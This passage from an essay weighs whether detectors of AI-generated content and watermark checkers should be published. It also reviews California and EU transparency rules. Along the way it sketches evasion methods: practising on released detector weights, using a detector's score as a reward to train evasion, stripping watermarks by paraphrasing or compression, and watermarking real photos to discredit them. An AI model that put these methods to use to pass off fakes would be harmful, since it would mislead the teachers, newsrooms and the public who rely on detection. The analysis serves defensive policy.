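Challenging a verdict doesn't usually require the full model either. A student accused of using AI needs to know how often the detector is wrong about essays like hers, and she needs an independent expert who can test it. The model's weights would be of little use to her, but a deceiver could practise on them immediately. Owners can publish error rates at much less risk. They may still have to explain individual verdicts, since people may not believe that a video is fake if nobody says how the detector reached that conclusion.

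### Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply without a key?

The fourth premise depends on a feature of ciphers that most detectors lack. If an enemy learns a key, the cipher's users can protect new messages by switching to another key. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and with a good cipher, a wrong guess gives no hint about how close it was.

A deceiver only needs to find one fake that passes, which doesn't require discovering the detector's weights. That might take 1,000 tries, or fewer if the detector reports scores. Retraining is also a poor substitute for changing a key, because the new detector may share the old one's weaknesses, as Originality shared those of a free text detector.

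Some detectors do have a key, including those that check text for a watermark. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* explains that only someone with the key can run the check, because nobody else knows which words should match. A company can also attach a digitally signed label to an image. It signs the label with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with a public one, so the company can give everybody the complete checker without enabling them to forge its signature.

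Keys make watermarks hard to forge, but they don't stop people from removing them. Paraphrasing can destroy a text watermark. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), common screenshot tools, file compression and image editors can remove watermarks from pictures and video. Someone without the key can also put a real photograph through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for a watermark, and then dismiss the photograph as AI-made.

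Kerckhoffs's principle therefore applies to forging a mark but not to removing one, and it gives little support for publishing detectors that look for accidental traces of AI. Under a weaker but still useful version of the principle, owners can publish their method if its success depends on information that deceivers don't have and can't easily work out. For example, a spam filter's code can be public while the word probabilities it learned from one person's mail stay private.

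### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed their case for openness from computer security, where conditions are unusually favourable to it. When somebody reports a software flaw, programmers can often fix it within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, which is expensive and has to be done one building at a time.

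Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without publication, whether they can understand and use it, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. They also ask whether defenders would learn anything new from publication, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the research but not to discover it themselves.

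OpenAI's free text detector, RoBERTa-large, is a good test case. Without it, some deceivers could have trained a similar detector, and others could have bought scores cheaply from a commercial one. The detector is easy to turn into an attack because its score can serve directly as a reward for training a model to evade it. Most students would not know how to do this, but a company that sells humanising tools would, and its customers need no skill.

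Defenders gained a free detector and a standard one for research, but by 2025 the detector produced too many false accusations to be usable in practice. Developers can train better detectors on disguised text, but this can increase false accusations, and they can't update copies already downloaded.

Publishing the trained model now probably helps deceivers more than teachers, mainly because practising against it also makes a better detector less effective. But withholding it would have achieved little when other companies were selling scores to anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of excuse. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise each can justify publishing by pointing to the others.

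They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, so their framework isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

### Comparing the options

An owner can combine several ways of giving access.

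| Option | What a deceiver gets | What an honest user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Unlimited private practice and a training target | Free, private checks and a chance to inspect or improve the detector |
| Limited queries | A few tries per account | Enough checks for occasional use, but too few for a busy newsroom |
| Vetted access | Nothing, unless an approved user leaks it or loses a password | A strong detector for approved users, and escalation for some others |
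| Delayed release | Nothing at first, then the full model | Protected verdicts for early users, and an older detector for everyone else |
| Random variation | Less reliable feedback from each try | Verdicts that may change from one check to the next |
| Public detector backed by a held-out one | Practice against the public detector only | A quick check for everyone, and a second one for important cases |

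Delaying a detector's release protects its verdicts on anything that deceivers have already released. A student who handed in an essay in June can't reword it when the detector comes out in December. Delay also gives the owner time to build a successor, much as delayed disclosure of a software flaw gives the company time to repair it. But delay fails if someone else can rebuild the detector. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students made their own version and published it to show that partial release was futile.

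A deceiver needs more queries to practice against a service that varies its detector at random. Suppose the service has ten detectors and picks one at random for each query. A fake that evades seven of them passes 70% of the time, so the deceiver learns little from a single pass. The same fake has only a 3% chance of passing ten times in a row, so ten straight passes would be good evidence that a fake evades nearly all the detectors. He therefore needs up to ten times as many queries for each version, which is a serious obstacle if queries are strictly limited but a small one if they are unlimited. Honest users would also struggle to explain why the same video passed once and later failed.

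A held-out detector can stay useful for a long time if its owner rarely reveals its verdicts. If she announces 20 verdicts a year, a deceiver who needs 1,000 tries to beat it would have to wait 50 years. Leibowicz and colleagues similarly suggest reserving the strongest detectors for media that could affect millions of people and offering weaker versions through vetted organisations. The held-out detector should also work on a different principle from the public one, so the two don't share weaknesses.

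For detectors that look for accidental traces, a public detector backed by a private one seems the best of these arrangements. Ordinary users get a detector, and the private one is kept in reserve against deceivers who have practised on the public one. The weakness is that most fakes will never reach the private detector. For signed labels, full release is better, because anyone can then check a file and the owner loses little.

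### Laws that require public checkers

California and the European Union now require AI companies to make their systems' output recognisable. The rules mostly concern tools that read marks the company has added, not detectors that try to recognise any AI-made content.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a later law moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). The state rewrote the act on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. The act used to cover only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any that the public in California can use, with a few exceptions (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

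The amended text, available from CalMatters (2026), requires each provider to offer a free "disclosure verification tool" that lets people assess whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, video or sound recording. The tool doesn't have to recognise text or other companies' output, and the provider can meet the requirement by directing users to a suitable third-party tool.

The tool must be public, but providers may set "reasonable limitations on access" to protect their systems or prevent malicious use. They must also let other software use it automatically, which helps newsrooms check thousands of files but could also help deceivers refine a fake by testing many versions. Providers can't demand more personal information than is strictly necessary to comply with the law. This protects whistleblowers and other honest users but makes vetting difficult, so providers may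 find it easier to limit the number of queries than to check who is making them.

Coverage should grow when platforms start reading the marks automatically. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, large online platforms will have further duties from 1 January 2027, including reading information about where content came from if that information follows widely adopted standards.

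In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. According to the web page for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply. The grace period has only just ended, so there has been little time to see whether providers of older systems are complying.

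The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally calls for images, audio and video to carry both signed information attached to the file and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry attached information, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) puts at roughly 150 words.

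Companies that sign the code also have to provide a way to detect their marks. The law firm Freshfields says this must in principle be free, except for providers that have fewer than a million monthly users and face substantial costs. Detectors for content that has lost its marks are optional. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the code treats them as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards.

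The code lets companies restrict their text checkers to verified experts. The stated reason is that watermarks are less reliable in text, not that deceivers might practise on a public checker. The restriction does make practice harder, but it also lets fewer people check a text for themselves.

Anthropic treats files differently from text, and anyone can check a file with the tool in *Check if a file was made with Claude*, which looks for a signed label. The tool runs in the user's browser and the file never leaves the device, so Anthropic can't see what people test. Open access probably doesn't help deceivers much, since they can remove a label without practicing on the tool.

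Anthropic's text checker is available only to certain organisations, which have to request access. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, along with some businesses that need to check their own output. Opace (2026), a marketing agency that tracks these policies, reports that OpenAI also restricts text verification and doesn't say which ChatGPT models or responses carry a watermark. A university may therefore be able to check a student's essay for Claude's watermark, while the student would need an approved organisation to repeat the check.
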